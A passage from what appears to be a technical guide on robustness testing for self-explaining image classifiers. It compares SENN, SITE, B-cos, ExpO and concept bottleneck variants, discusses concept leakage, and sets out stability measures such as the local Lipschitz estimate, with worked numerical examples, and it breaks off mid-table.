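If a SENN has too few concepts, each one has to cover several things. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately used only five in their main MNIST example, which made the network group digits into broad types. With more concepts, each can be narrower, but the user has more grids of images to interpret. Their poster for the paper shows an explanation with 20 learned concepts, which for ten digit classes means 200 relevance scores per image, of which the user sees 20. The number of concepts also affects robustness scores, because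 a distance between two lists of 20 numbers isn't directly comparable with one between two lists of five. Testers comparing SENN with another concept model should give both the same number of concepts where possible.

When the penalty weight λ is 0, nothing ties the relevance scores to the slopes they are supposed to represent. If λ is very high, the network approaches a linear function of its concepts and may lose accuracy. A value from one paper may not suit another, because gradients depend on the scale of the input. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 divides both the input gradient and the penalty by 255, so the same λ has far less effect.

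Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem for their own penalty by setting its weight relative to the classification or regression loss. At a setting of 0.1, the penalty starts at a tenth of the main loss, which they measure on one batch at the start of training. The same procedure would work for SENN. A fair baseline also requires reporting accuracy and stability at several values of λ, since a single value could make SENN look either inaccurate or unstable.

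The relevance network usually has most of SENN's capacity. For CIFAR-10, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used two convolutional layers for the concepts and five much wider ones for the relevance scores. This keeps the concepts simple but leaves the complicated part of the calculation in the relevance scores, which are supposed to stay stable. In Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues simplify the relevance scores instead. Each feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all, and a class uses five features on average. If these relations are the same for every image, the relevance scores cannot be unstable, and only the features need testing for robustness. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that Q-SENN keeps most or all of an ordinary network's accuracy on more complex datasets, so it is a better choice when the images are too difficult for the 2018 SENN.

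### SITE and explanations that move with the image

SENN is a suitable baseline for models that learn their own concepts and weight them separately for each input. If the new model produces heatmaps, SITE is a closer match.

SITE uses an ordinary feature extractor to turn an image into a feature vector z. A second network generates one prototype wᵢ for each class from z, so the prototypes vary with the image, unlike ProtoPNet's stored ones. The score for class i is wᵢᵀz, which has the same algebraic form as SENN, with the features as concepts and the prototype as relevance scores. Multiplying wᵢ and z entry by entry gives each feature's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Wang and Wang enlarge the contributions to the size of the image and overlay them as a heatmap. They acknowledge that the enlargement is only a rough approximation.

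The training differs from SENN's. For each image, SITE does the following:

1. Apply a random rotation and shift to the image.
2. Generate the class prototypes for the altered image.
3. Undo the rotation and shift on the prototypes.
4. Penalise any difference between each restored prototype and the features of unaltered images from its class.

SITE's prototypes must turn and shift with the image, a property called transformation equivariance, while still resembling their classes. SITE needs no gradient penalty, but its design does not protect against small pixel changes that leave the object where it is.

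The extra structure didn't reduce accuracy. SITE scored 89.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, three points above an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same images. Both models scored about 89% on randomly transformed images, which they had also been trained on. SITE is therefore the better baseline when the new model explains its predictions with heatmaps and the test moves or rotates the object. It is still worth including in a test with an ℓ∞ budget, but as a model trained for a different kind of robustness.

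### B-cos networks and aligned weights

B-cos networks also explain a prediction in terms of pixels, but they change the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by its input x, which gives ‖w‖‖x‖cos α, where α is the angle between the two vectors. *COMIX* (2025), which builds prototype explanations on these networks, describes the replacement. In a form that also covers negative cosines, it is

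‖w‖‖x‖ · |cos α|ᴮ · sign(cos α).

With B = 1, this is the ordinary unit. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the maximum output instead of half, while a perfectly aligned input still produces the maximum. Because poor alignment now reduces the output more, training turns the weights towards the input patterns that matter for the task. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that alignment increased notably as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

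The formula equals |cos α|ᴮ⁻¹ · wᵀx, a linear unit with a multiplier that depends on the input. A stack of such layers is therefore equivalent to a single input-dependent matrix, f(x) = W(x)x, and the row of W(x) for the predicted class is the explanation. This has the same form as θ(x)ᵀx in SENN's derivation. The alignment makes these weights informative, whereas SENN relies on its stability penalty.

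Alignment doesn't limit how fast W(x) changes between neighbouring images, and no term in the formula compares them. B-cos is a good baseline for a new model that gives pixel-level attributions and keeps a standard architecture, since *B-cos Networks* also builds B-cos versions of common networks. It is a poor match for a model that explains through concepts.

### ExpO and the case for leaving the architecture alone

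ExpO, the method of Plumb and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training of any differentiable network without changing its structure. A post hoc method such as LIME still produces the explanation, but the penalty makes the network easier to explain this way.

The main version, ExpO-Fidelity, draws random points around a training input, fits a linear model to the network's predictions at those points, and adds the average squared error of the fit to the loss. This penalty is small if the network is close to linear in that neighbourhood. Unlike SENN's gradient penalty, it covers a region whose size the builder chooses.

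The fit needs at least as many points as input values, since with fewer points a linear model could match all of them exactly and the penalty would be zero. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of input values. This is negligible for COMPAS-sized data, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 3,072³ is about 29 billion. A faster version varies one randomly chosen input at a time.

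On seven regression datasets, ExpO-Fidelity improved how well the explanations matched the network by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%, with equal or slightly better accuracy. Plumb and colleagues also asked people to use a model's explanations to raise its predicted house price, changing one feature at a time. The 54 participants whose results they kept needed 8.0 steps on average with ExpO and 11.45 without it.

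ExpO-Stability, a simpler version for images, only requires that the output change little within the neighbourhood. On MNIST it kept accuracy at 99% and cut the average squared change in saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008. Some of that reduction may be due to scale, because a network whose output hardly changes has small gradients, and the differences between small gradients are small too.

The direct comparison with SENN used the breast cancer data. Plumb and colleagues tuned one ExpO model for accuracy and increased the penalty on another until its accuracy fell to about SENN's level. When LIME explained the models, the average squared error between explanation and network was 0.0035 for the second ExpO model and 0.013 for SENN. But SENN is designed to produce its own explanations, and with these its error fell to 0.000031, roughly a hundred times lower than the ExpO model's. SENN's own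 explanations also varied nearly 90 times as much between neighbouring points as the ExpO model's, though the size of that gap depends on how each method scales its coefficients. Plumb and colleagues call the two sets of results generally comparable, despite these large differences in opposite directions.

ExpO is the better baseline when a paper claims that a new architecture makes attributions more stable, especially on tabular data. If an ordinary network with an extra penalty does as well, the architecture was unnecessary. ExpO is less suitable when the claim is that the prediction depends on the explanation, because an ExpO network doesn't use LIME's output to make its prediction. Plumb and colleagues also say that ExpO does not address adversarial attacks on explanations, so a good result with random neighbours doesn't show how stable the explanations would be under a worst-case search.

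## Building a concept-bottleneck baseline and choosing its variant

Almost any image network can become a CBM if its training images have concept labels. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units, one per concept, and add an error term that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The layers up to and including this one form the concept stage g, and the later layers form the class stage f. At test time the model needs no concept labels, because f uses the scores that g predicts.

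For CUB, g was the image network Inception-v3 and f was a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of 112 attribute scores. For the OAI knee X-rays, g was an 18-layer ResNet and f was a small three-layer network.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Let c be the true concepts and y the true class, L_C the concept error summed over all concepts, and L_Y the class error. Koh and colleagues compare three training modes, each of which adds up its errors over the training examples:

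- **Independent** training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The class stage learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time.
- **Sequential** training fits g in the same way, then keeps it fixed and fits f to its outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint** training fits both stages at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

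The λ in joint training weights the concept error and is unrelated to SENN's stability penalty. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer isn't trained to match the concept labels. As λ grows, the model approaches a sequentially trained one.

| Training | OAI grade error | OAI concept error | CUB species error | CUB concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
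| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The OAI figures are root mean square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by training linear probes, simple models that predict the concepts from the network's internal activations.

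The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on OAI. On CUB it lowered accuracy by more than six points with independent or sequential training and by 2.4 points with joint training, which can adjust the concepts to help predict the class. A concept error of 3.4% on CUB means that about four of the 112 attributes are wrong in an average explanation, even when the image is unperturbed.

Koh and colleagues also probed a SENN on OAI and found a concept error of 0.676, almost the same as the ordinary network's. SENN's learned concepts therefore matched the radiologists' concepts no better than the hidden layers of a network with no interpretable design did. Koh and colleagues could not run SENN on CUB because its default code needed too much memory.

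A paper that uses a CBM as a baseline should report λ as well as the training mode. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for OAI and λ = 0.01 for CUB. Sinha and colleagues used 0.001 for CUB but cited Koh and colleagues for the value, so the two papers' joint CUB models may differ.

It also matters whether f receives the scores as logits or probabilities. In the sequential and joint CUB models, f takes logits, the raw numbers that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 and a logit of 8 to almost exactly 1, so a perturbation can change a logit greatly while barely changing the probability. When Koh and colleagues gave f the probabilities instead, the joint model's species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting its concepts by hand became more effective.

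### Correcting a concept by hand

When a person edits a concept score and f recomputes the class, Koh and colleagues call it an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give the example of a black bird with a black beak, which a CBM may reclassify from crow to raven when its size changes from medium to large. With invented figures and a linear class stage, the calculation might look like this:

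| Concept | Predicted score | Corrected score | Weight for crow | Weight for raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plumage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium size | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Large size | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| **Total before correction** | | | **3.2** | **1.6** |
| **Total after correction** | | | **0.8** | **4.8** |

The model first predicts a crow. A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is large corrects both size scores, and the prediction becomes a raven. Koh and colleagues likewise correct related CUB attributes as a group, since a person who knows the wing colour can correct every wing-colour attribute. When f takes logits as input, they set an attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute is present and to the 5th if it is absent.

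An intervention also shows how far a score can move before the class changes. If the two size scores always add up to 1, the prediction switches to raven once "large size" passes about 0.43. Li and colleagues count a concept as present only when its score exceeds 0.5, so between about 0.43 and 0.5 the explanation would still describe a medium-sized bird although the prediction is already raven.

On OAI, correcting two concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, because its class stage had learned from true concepts. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint OAI model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, evidently because its class stage relied on other information in those scores.

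### How a concept score carries hidden information

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of crows and ravens, and "black wings" is the only concept. The true concept label is 1 for both species, so it cannot distinguish them. The concept stage gives every crow a score of 0.97 and every raven a score of 0.91. All these scores are well above 0.5, so they count as accurate.

The class stage can still learn to compute 100s − 94, where s is the score, and predict a crow when the result is positive. The result is +3 for every crow and −3 for every raven, so the class stage never makes a mistake. The 0.06 difference in scores reveals the species, even though "black wings" is supposed to describe only wing color. Researchers call this concept leakage.

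If a birdwatcher now confirms that a raven's wings are black and sets that concept's score to 1, the class stage gets +6 and wrongly predicts a crow, even though the correction was right.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the soft scores ĉ give about the class y beyond what the hard concepts c give. Soft scores can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas hard concepts are either 0 or 1. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty (crow or raven), and the soft score removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

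Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. They trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on MNIST images that included no 4s or 5s. Both true concept labels were always 0, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the model reached 69%. Training was sequential, so the concept stage received no information about which digits were odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far the image lies from the concept boundary, such as the one between 4s and other digits, and so carries some information about where the image lies among those other digits.

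Leaving out a relevant concept makes the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, and the model had labels for only two. The third concept matters only when those two disagree, which is half the time, so a classifier given only the true values of the two labelled concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained CBMs exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or lower, because their two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept.

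Hard concepts reduce leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy from a high level to nearly 50% on artificial datasets whose concepts gave no information about the class. But many hard concepts together can still carry unintended information about an image. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts by random cuts through the space of pixel values, and a network using them separated odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy from soft scores and 78.3% from hard ones. These figures contradict Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), which reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with hard concepts.

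The training mode has a large effect on what a concept score encodes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained OAI models with a single concept each and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, the grade error was 0.80 with the true value, 0.79 with the independent model, 0.75 with the sequential model and 0.44 with the joint model. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so joint training had put nearly all the useful information about the X-ray into a single score.

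Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage, so a builder has to check for it separately. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing the class accuracy from soft concept scores with that from hard ones, since a large gap may mean that the concepts are irrelevant or need refining. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a finer check. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, then trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the lowest-ranked concepts and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier performs much better, the predicted scores are leaking information about the class.

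### A wing score that does not come from the wing

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to find which pixels each concept score depended on. On CUB, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training, so joint training alone does not explain it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reported that the bird's eye often received much of the relevance, and that models scored concepts that were not visible in the image, such as the length of a hidden bill.

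CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, which probably encourages a network to recognise the species from the bird's head and infer the wing and leg concepts from that, without using those parts of the image.

Saliency maps are weak evidence here because they are fragile, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Covering part of the image is a more direct test. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment by Raman and colleagues in which CBMs kept giving values for certain concepts after a mask had completely hidden the relevant part.

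### Reading a changed score

When a perturbation raises the "red belly" score from 0.1 to 0.9, the explanation has changed in the way that matters to its user, who now reads that the belly is red. This is true whatever caused the score to rise. However, the rise does not show that the network detected red in the belly, because the score may have responded to pixels around the eye or to evidence about the species.

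Leakage also means that a smaller change in a concept score can matter more than a larger one. In the leakage example, a perturbation that lowers a crow's black-wings score from 0.97 to 0.91 changes the predicted class, but the explanation still lists black wings. If another concept has a small weight in the class stage, its score could rise from 0.45 to 0.55, switching the concept from absent to present in the explanation with almost no effect on the prediction. A tester who counts only concepts that cross 0.5 would miss the first change, and one who measures only the distance between scores would rate it as smaller than the second.

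Testers should therefore report the raw scores, the list of concepts counted as present, and a leakage check on the unperturbed model. On a dataset with attribute masks, such as RIVAL-10, they can also cover an attribute and see whether its score falls. If it doesn't, a stable score is no evidence that the network reliably detects that attribute.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. It calls leakage benign if it supplies the class information missing from the list while keeping the model's information about each concept in a known place, where a person can still correct it.

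His main example is a hybrid CBM for CUB with only 22 labelled concepts and 500 additional unnamed units. He adds a penalty equal to the class error measured with every concept set to its true value, which pushes the class stage to use the named concepts. The hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts, and its concept scores were almost as good. For each species, he then compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent CBMs with different random starting points. Without the penalty, an average of 2.0 matched.

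This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and respond properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky designs barely respond to corrections when concepts are missing and the penalty is absent. But none of these measurements involves perturbed images. In the hybrid, a perturbation can change the predicted class through the 500 unnamed units while all 22 displayed scores stay the same. A stable explanation is therefore less informative than in a standard CBM, so a robustness test should also measure changes in the unnamed units.

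### The main variants

Most of the CBM variants that serve as baselines change either what the class stage receives or where the concepts come from.

Havasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the design with hard concepts and a side channel. The class stage receives only 0s and 1s from the concepts, so it can't use small differences such as the one between 0.97 and 0.91. Since this usually lowers accuracy, a side channel passes further information from the image to the class stage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the side channel improves performance but weakens interpretability and intervention. The user sees a list of concepts but not what passes through the side channel.

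*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes how Havasi and colleagues also turn scores into hard concepts by random sampling. The model draws several sets of 0s and 1s, using each score as a probability, and averages the resulting predictions. In the leakage example, the class stage would receive a 1 in 97% of draws for a crow and 91% for a raven, so it could barely tell them apart. If the model uses a fixed threshold instead, the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere, so a worst-case search will stall unless it targets the scores before the threshold.

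Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept by two vectors instead of one number. One vector stands for the concept being present and the other for its being absent, and the network computes both from the image. It also predicts a probability p that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

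If p = 0.1, the present vector is (2, 1) and the absent vector is (0, −1), then the class stage receives (0.2, −0.8). A person who knows that the concept is present sets p to 1, and the class stage receives (2, 1). Training prepares the model for this by replacing randomly chosen probabilities with the true labels.

The explanation is the list of probabilities, but the class stage uses the mixed vectors. If a perturbation changes the absent vector to (1, −1) while p stays at 0.1, the class stage receives (1.1, −0.8), and the prediction may change even though the explanation has not. CEM computes p from a single weighted sum of the entries in both vectors, so changes that cancel in the sum do not change p. A tester should therefore record the mixed vectors as well as the probabilities.

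A post hoc CBM adds concepts to a trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) builds a bank of concept vectors from labelled examples of each concept or, where there are none, from text descriptions that a model such as CLIP places in the same space as images. Each concept's score is the projection of the image's features onto its vector, and a simple classifier uses the scores to predict the class. For a concept vector of length 1, the score can change by no more than the features do, so any large instability in the score comes from the original network. The PCBM-h version adds a second predictor that works directly from the features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) says such a direct connection preserves the original performance but makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck.

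*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) avoids concept annotation. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), it gets a list of concepts from GPT-3 and uses a CLIP-based method to learn a projection from the network's features to those concepts. The final layer can be sparse, so that each class depends on only a few concepts. Because the concept names come from GPT-3 and the scores from CLIP, nobody has checked that a high score for "striped back" means the image shows a striped back. The tester can measure how much the scores change but needs separate labels to tell whether they were correct.

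Probabilistic CBMs treat each concept as a draw from a probability distribution rather than a fixed value. Espinosa Zarlenga groups them with CEMs because both represent concepts as vectors that depend on the image and can carry extra information. A tester also has to separate the effect of a perturbation from random variation between draws, for example by using the same random numbers for the original and perturbed images.

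*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) changes how people correct concepts but not the underlying CBM, whether independent or joint. A robustness test without corrections therefore measures only that underlying model. ProtoCBM combines a concept bottleneck with prototypes. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 design of this kind by Huang and colleagues, which uses prototypes from particular layers to tie concepts more closely to places in the image. It is meant to address the problem that Margeloiu and colleagues found, rather than leakage.

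| Variant | Are concept labels needed? | Can information bypass the displayed concepts? | What counts as the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Yes | No separate path, but scores can leak | Concept scores |
| Hard concepts with a side channel | Yes | Yes, through the side channel | Each concept as present or absent |
| Concept embeddings | Yes | Yes, in the vectors | Concept probabilities |
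| Post hoc CBM | Labelled examples or text descriptions | Only in PCBM-h | Projections onto concept vectors |
| Label-free CBM | No | No separate path, but scores can leak | Scores for generated concepts |
| Probabilistic CBM | Yes | Yes, in the vectors | Concept probabilities |
| Interactive CBM | Yes | Same as the underlying CBM | Concept scores, some corrected by a person |
| ProtoCBM | Yes | No separate path, but scores can leak | Concept scores and their prototypes |

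Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites *Concept bottleneck large language models* by Sun and colleagues, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) cites a version by Ismail and colleagues for protein design. A pixel budget has no direct equivalent for text because text consists of separate words or word fragments. A tester would have to replace some of these or alter the vectors that represent them, and the scores would not be comparable with those from CUB or OAI.

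### Picking one

The standard CBM is the best starting point for a labelled image dataset, preferably trained both sequentially and jointly. Joint training usually gives higher accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues found that sequential training gives more robust concepts, so a paper that tests only the joint form may be using a baseline that is easier to beat on robustness. Independent training suits a paper about interventions.

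If the new model has a side channel or uses concept vectors, the comparison should include a CBM variant with the same feature. Otherwise the new model can keep its displayed concepts stable while class information bypasses them, which a standard CBM cannot do to the same extent. If the baseline is a label-free CBM, both models should use the same concept list where the new design allows it.

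## Measuring how much an explanation changes

A robustness test produces an explanation for the original input and another for the perturbed input, and a measure expresses the difference between them as a number. Measures differ mainly in which part of the explanation they compare and what they divide the change by, and either choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

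The usual measure for SENN is

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where x′ can be any input within a distance ε of x. Suppose a perturbation moves two relevance scores from (2.0, 1.5) to (2.3, 1.1), a distance of 0.5, and moves the concept scores by a distance of 0.1. The ratio is 5, and the estimate is the largest such ratio that a search can find. (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola print "argmax" in the formula, which would return the perturbed input instead of the ratio.) For methods that explain raw features, x replaces h(x), so the estimate divides by the change in the input.

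Small perturbations make no sense for some data. Adding 0.03 to a yes-or-no feature in COMPAS, for instance, produces a record that describes no possible person. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict x′ to real examples within ε of x. Their robustness paper uses examples from the COMPAS test set of about 600 people. This version needs no search, and the worst pair is always two real cases. One pair in the SENN paper differs only in whether the record lists the person as African American. But this version can detect instability only between examples that happen to be close, and hardly any two large photographs in a test set lie within a small ε of each other.

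Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of the estimate is ideal and use it only to compare methods. Even a comparison between two SENNs can be misleading, because the estimate depends on scale. If a builder multiplies every concept score by 10 and divides every relevance score by 10, their products and the prediction stay the same, but the estimate falls by a factor of 100. A less stable concept stage can also improve the estimate. In the example above, if the concept scores had moved by 1.0 instead of 0.1, the ratio would have been 0.5 instead of 5.

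### A reversed explanation that scores zero

Take a model with two concepts, "diagonal stroke" and "closed loop", and relevance scores fixed at θ = (1, 1). A perturbation moves the concept scores h from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of the closed loop | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Output** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

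The relevance scores have not changed, so the numerator of the estimate is 0. The denominator is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The estimate is therefore 0, the best possible value, even though the explanation has reversed.

The same happens in any model with constant θ. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, give the example of PrototypeDL, a prototype network whose concept scores are distances to stored prototypes and whose weights are fixed after training. Its local Lipschitz value is zero at every input, although small perturbations can change which prototype is nearest. A CBM with a linear class stage also has constant weights, so it would get a perfect score even if its concepts were fragile.

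Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a stability condition on h with respect to the input, which requires also measuring ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖. If the perturbation in the example had a length of 0.5, this ratio would be about 2.3. A tester can also compare the contributions θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), which a SENN user should see. In the example they change by 1.13. Comparing only the contributions would miss a concept whose score halves while its relevance doubles, so it is safest to record the concept scores and relevance scores as well.

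It is hard to say whether a distance of 1.13 between concept vectors is large, so Zheng and colleagues compare distances between different images. For each test image, they find the smallest distance from its concept scores to those of another natural image of the same class. They then perturb the image, keeping its predicted class, to find the smallest distance they can reach to the concept scores of an image from a different class. If the second distance is smaller, the perturbation has brought a 9, for example, closer to a 2 than two natural 9s usually are to each other. They computed the first distance using every pair in the test set but tried only 100 random target images for the second. Trying fewer targets can only make the minimum larger, so the comparison understates the fragility.

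For PrototypeDL they average over the prototypes of each class:

D(x, y) = √(mean of hⱼ(x)² over the prototypes j of class y).

If the two prototypes for the digit 2 lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, D is about 0.35. An explanation contradicts the prediction when another class has a smaller D than the predicted class. This check needs no threshold, but it works only when each prototype belongs to a class.

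### Absolute and relative change

The simplest alternative to a ratio is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius:

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r,

where e(x) is whatever part of the explanation the tester compares. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call this max-sensitivity, and *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes this form as the most common stability measure. It can never exceed r times the local Lipschitz value, if that value also divides by the change in the input.

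The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity can still select different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation of length 0.001 changes the explanation by 0.01, and another of length 0.1 changes it by 0.5. The ratios are 10 and 5, so the Lipschitz estimate selects the first, which no user would notice. Max-sensitivity selects the second. It also avoids rewarding unstable concepts, because it doesn't divide by the change in the concepts. It still depends on the scale of the explanation, so doubling every relevance score doubles max-sensitivity.

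Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, remove the scale by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖,

with the inner divisions made entry by entry and a small minimum, ε_min, for the denominator. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. Percentages exaggerate changes in small entries. A relevance score that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 has changed by 400%, while one that falls from 2 to 1 has changed by 50%. The formula is also undefined wherever an entry of x is exactly zero, as in the black background of an MNIST digit, so a tester has to add a small constant there.

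Agarwal and colleagues also object to dividing by the change in the input at all, because a model may behave differently on similar inputs. In a toy example, they perturb points without changing their predicted class, but the network's internal representation of some points becomes similar to that of the other class. They argue that a correct explanation should change for those points. They therefore define two more measures, one dividing by the percentage change in the internal representation and the other by the change in the output logits.

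These alternatives are awkward for self-explaining networks. In a CBM, the natural internal representation is the concept layer, which is also the explanation, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1 however far the concepts move. The output version works poorly for perturbations that don't change the output, which are the ones that explanation robustness tests are designed to find. In the reversed example, the output doesn't change, so the denominator is ε_min and the score depends almost entirely on the value the tester chose.

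The choice of denominator also affects the score. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on three tabular datasets, the input version gave a lower median score than either of the others for every explanation method, so a "relative stability" score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Newer work still starts from these definitions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews both the Lipschitz measure and the relative versions before taking a different approach.

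### Measures for lists of concepts

The user of a CBM often reads a list of the concepts that are present rather than a vector of scores. Sinha and colleagues count a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5. Let O be the set of concepts present before the perturbation and P the set present after it. They use four measures:

- The share erased is the fraction of concepts in O that an attack can push below 0.5 while the class stays the same. The attack targets each concept in a separate search.
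- The share introduced is the number of concepts in P but not in O, divided by the size of O.
- The share retained is |O ∩ P| / |O|.
- Jaccard similarity is |O ∩ P| / |O ∪ P|, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

The last three formulas in their appendix mix up intersections and unions and contradict the definitions in words, which are the ones to follow.

Because the attack searches for each erasure separately, a share of 60% for a list of five concepts means that three could each disappear in some perturbed image, but not necessarily in the same one. The share of concepts introduced can exceed 100%, and its possible range depends on the dataset. Sinha and colleagues' version of MNIST has 12 concepts: one for each digit, one for curved lines and one for straight lines. A 6 has two of them, so an attack could introduce ten more, or 500% of the original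 number. A 5 has three, which limits the share to 300%. Percentages from datasets with longer original lists are therefore not comparable with these.

The OAI concepts are continuous, so they can't be listed as present or absent. Sinha and colleagues instead count one as erased if its value changes by more than 2, and they also report the average and smallest change over the ten concepts. If one knee finding changes by 2 and the others don't change, the average is only 0.2 and the minimum is 0. Also reporting the largest change, which is 2 in this example, would help a tester who cares about a single false finding.

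### Flip rates and decision function sensitivity

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use three measures whose names are easy to misread. The researchers perturb an image generator instead of an image's pixels. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into concepts and then into a picture, which a classifier labels. They either add noise to the latent code or flip a chosen number of concepts, τ, between present and absent.

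| Measure | What it records | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept flip rate | Average number of concepts that change state in the generator's own list | The image generator |
| Prediction flip rate | Share of images whose predicted class changes | The classifier |
| Decision function sensitivity | Average Euclidean distance between the CBM's concept outputs before and after | The classifier's concept stage |

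Despite its name, the concept flip rate is the number of concepts that changed. When the tester flips τ concepts, it equals τ by construction, so it measures the strength of the perturbation and no property of the CBM. It is still useful with latent noise, where it can show that a perturbation was not small. At the largest noise level on RIVAL-10, for example, about 8 of the 18 concepts changed on average.

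Decision function sensitivity is the only one of the three that measures the CBM's explanation. It doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, so it mixes explanation robustness with prediction robustness. Averaging only over images that keep their class would separate the two. The measure also depends on the number and scale of the concepts, as does any distance between lists of scores.

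A low value isn't always good. If the generator changes a bird's black wings to white ones, the CBM's concept outputs should change too. Zhang and colleagues describe a CBM's concept outputs as comparatively stable because they changed little when ten concepts were flipped. But a model that barely responds to ten real changes may be failing to detect them. For deliberate concept flips, a better measure would be how often the CBM's score for each flipped concept moved in the right direction.

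### One perturbation, two rankings

Suppose two concept bottleneck models give the same scores to a photograph of a sparrow. A search then finds the worst perturbation for each model, and neither model's predicted class changes.

| Concept | Before, both models | Model A after | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped back | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Brown wings | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Short bill | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
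| White throat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Grey neck | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Pink legs | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Notched tail | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
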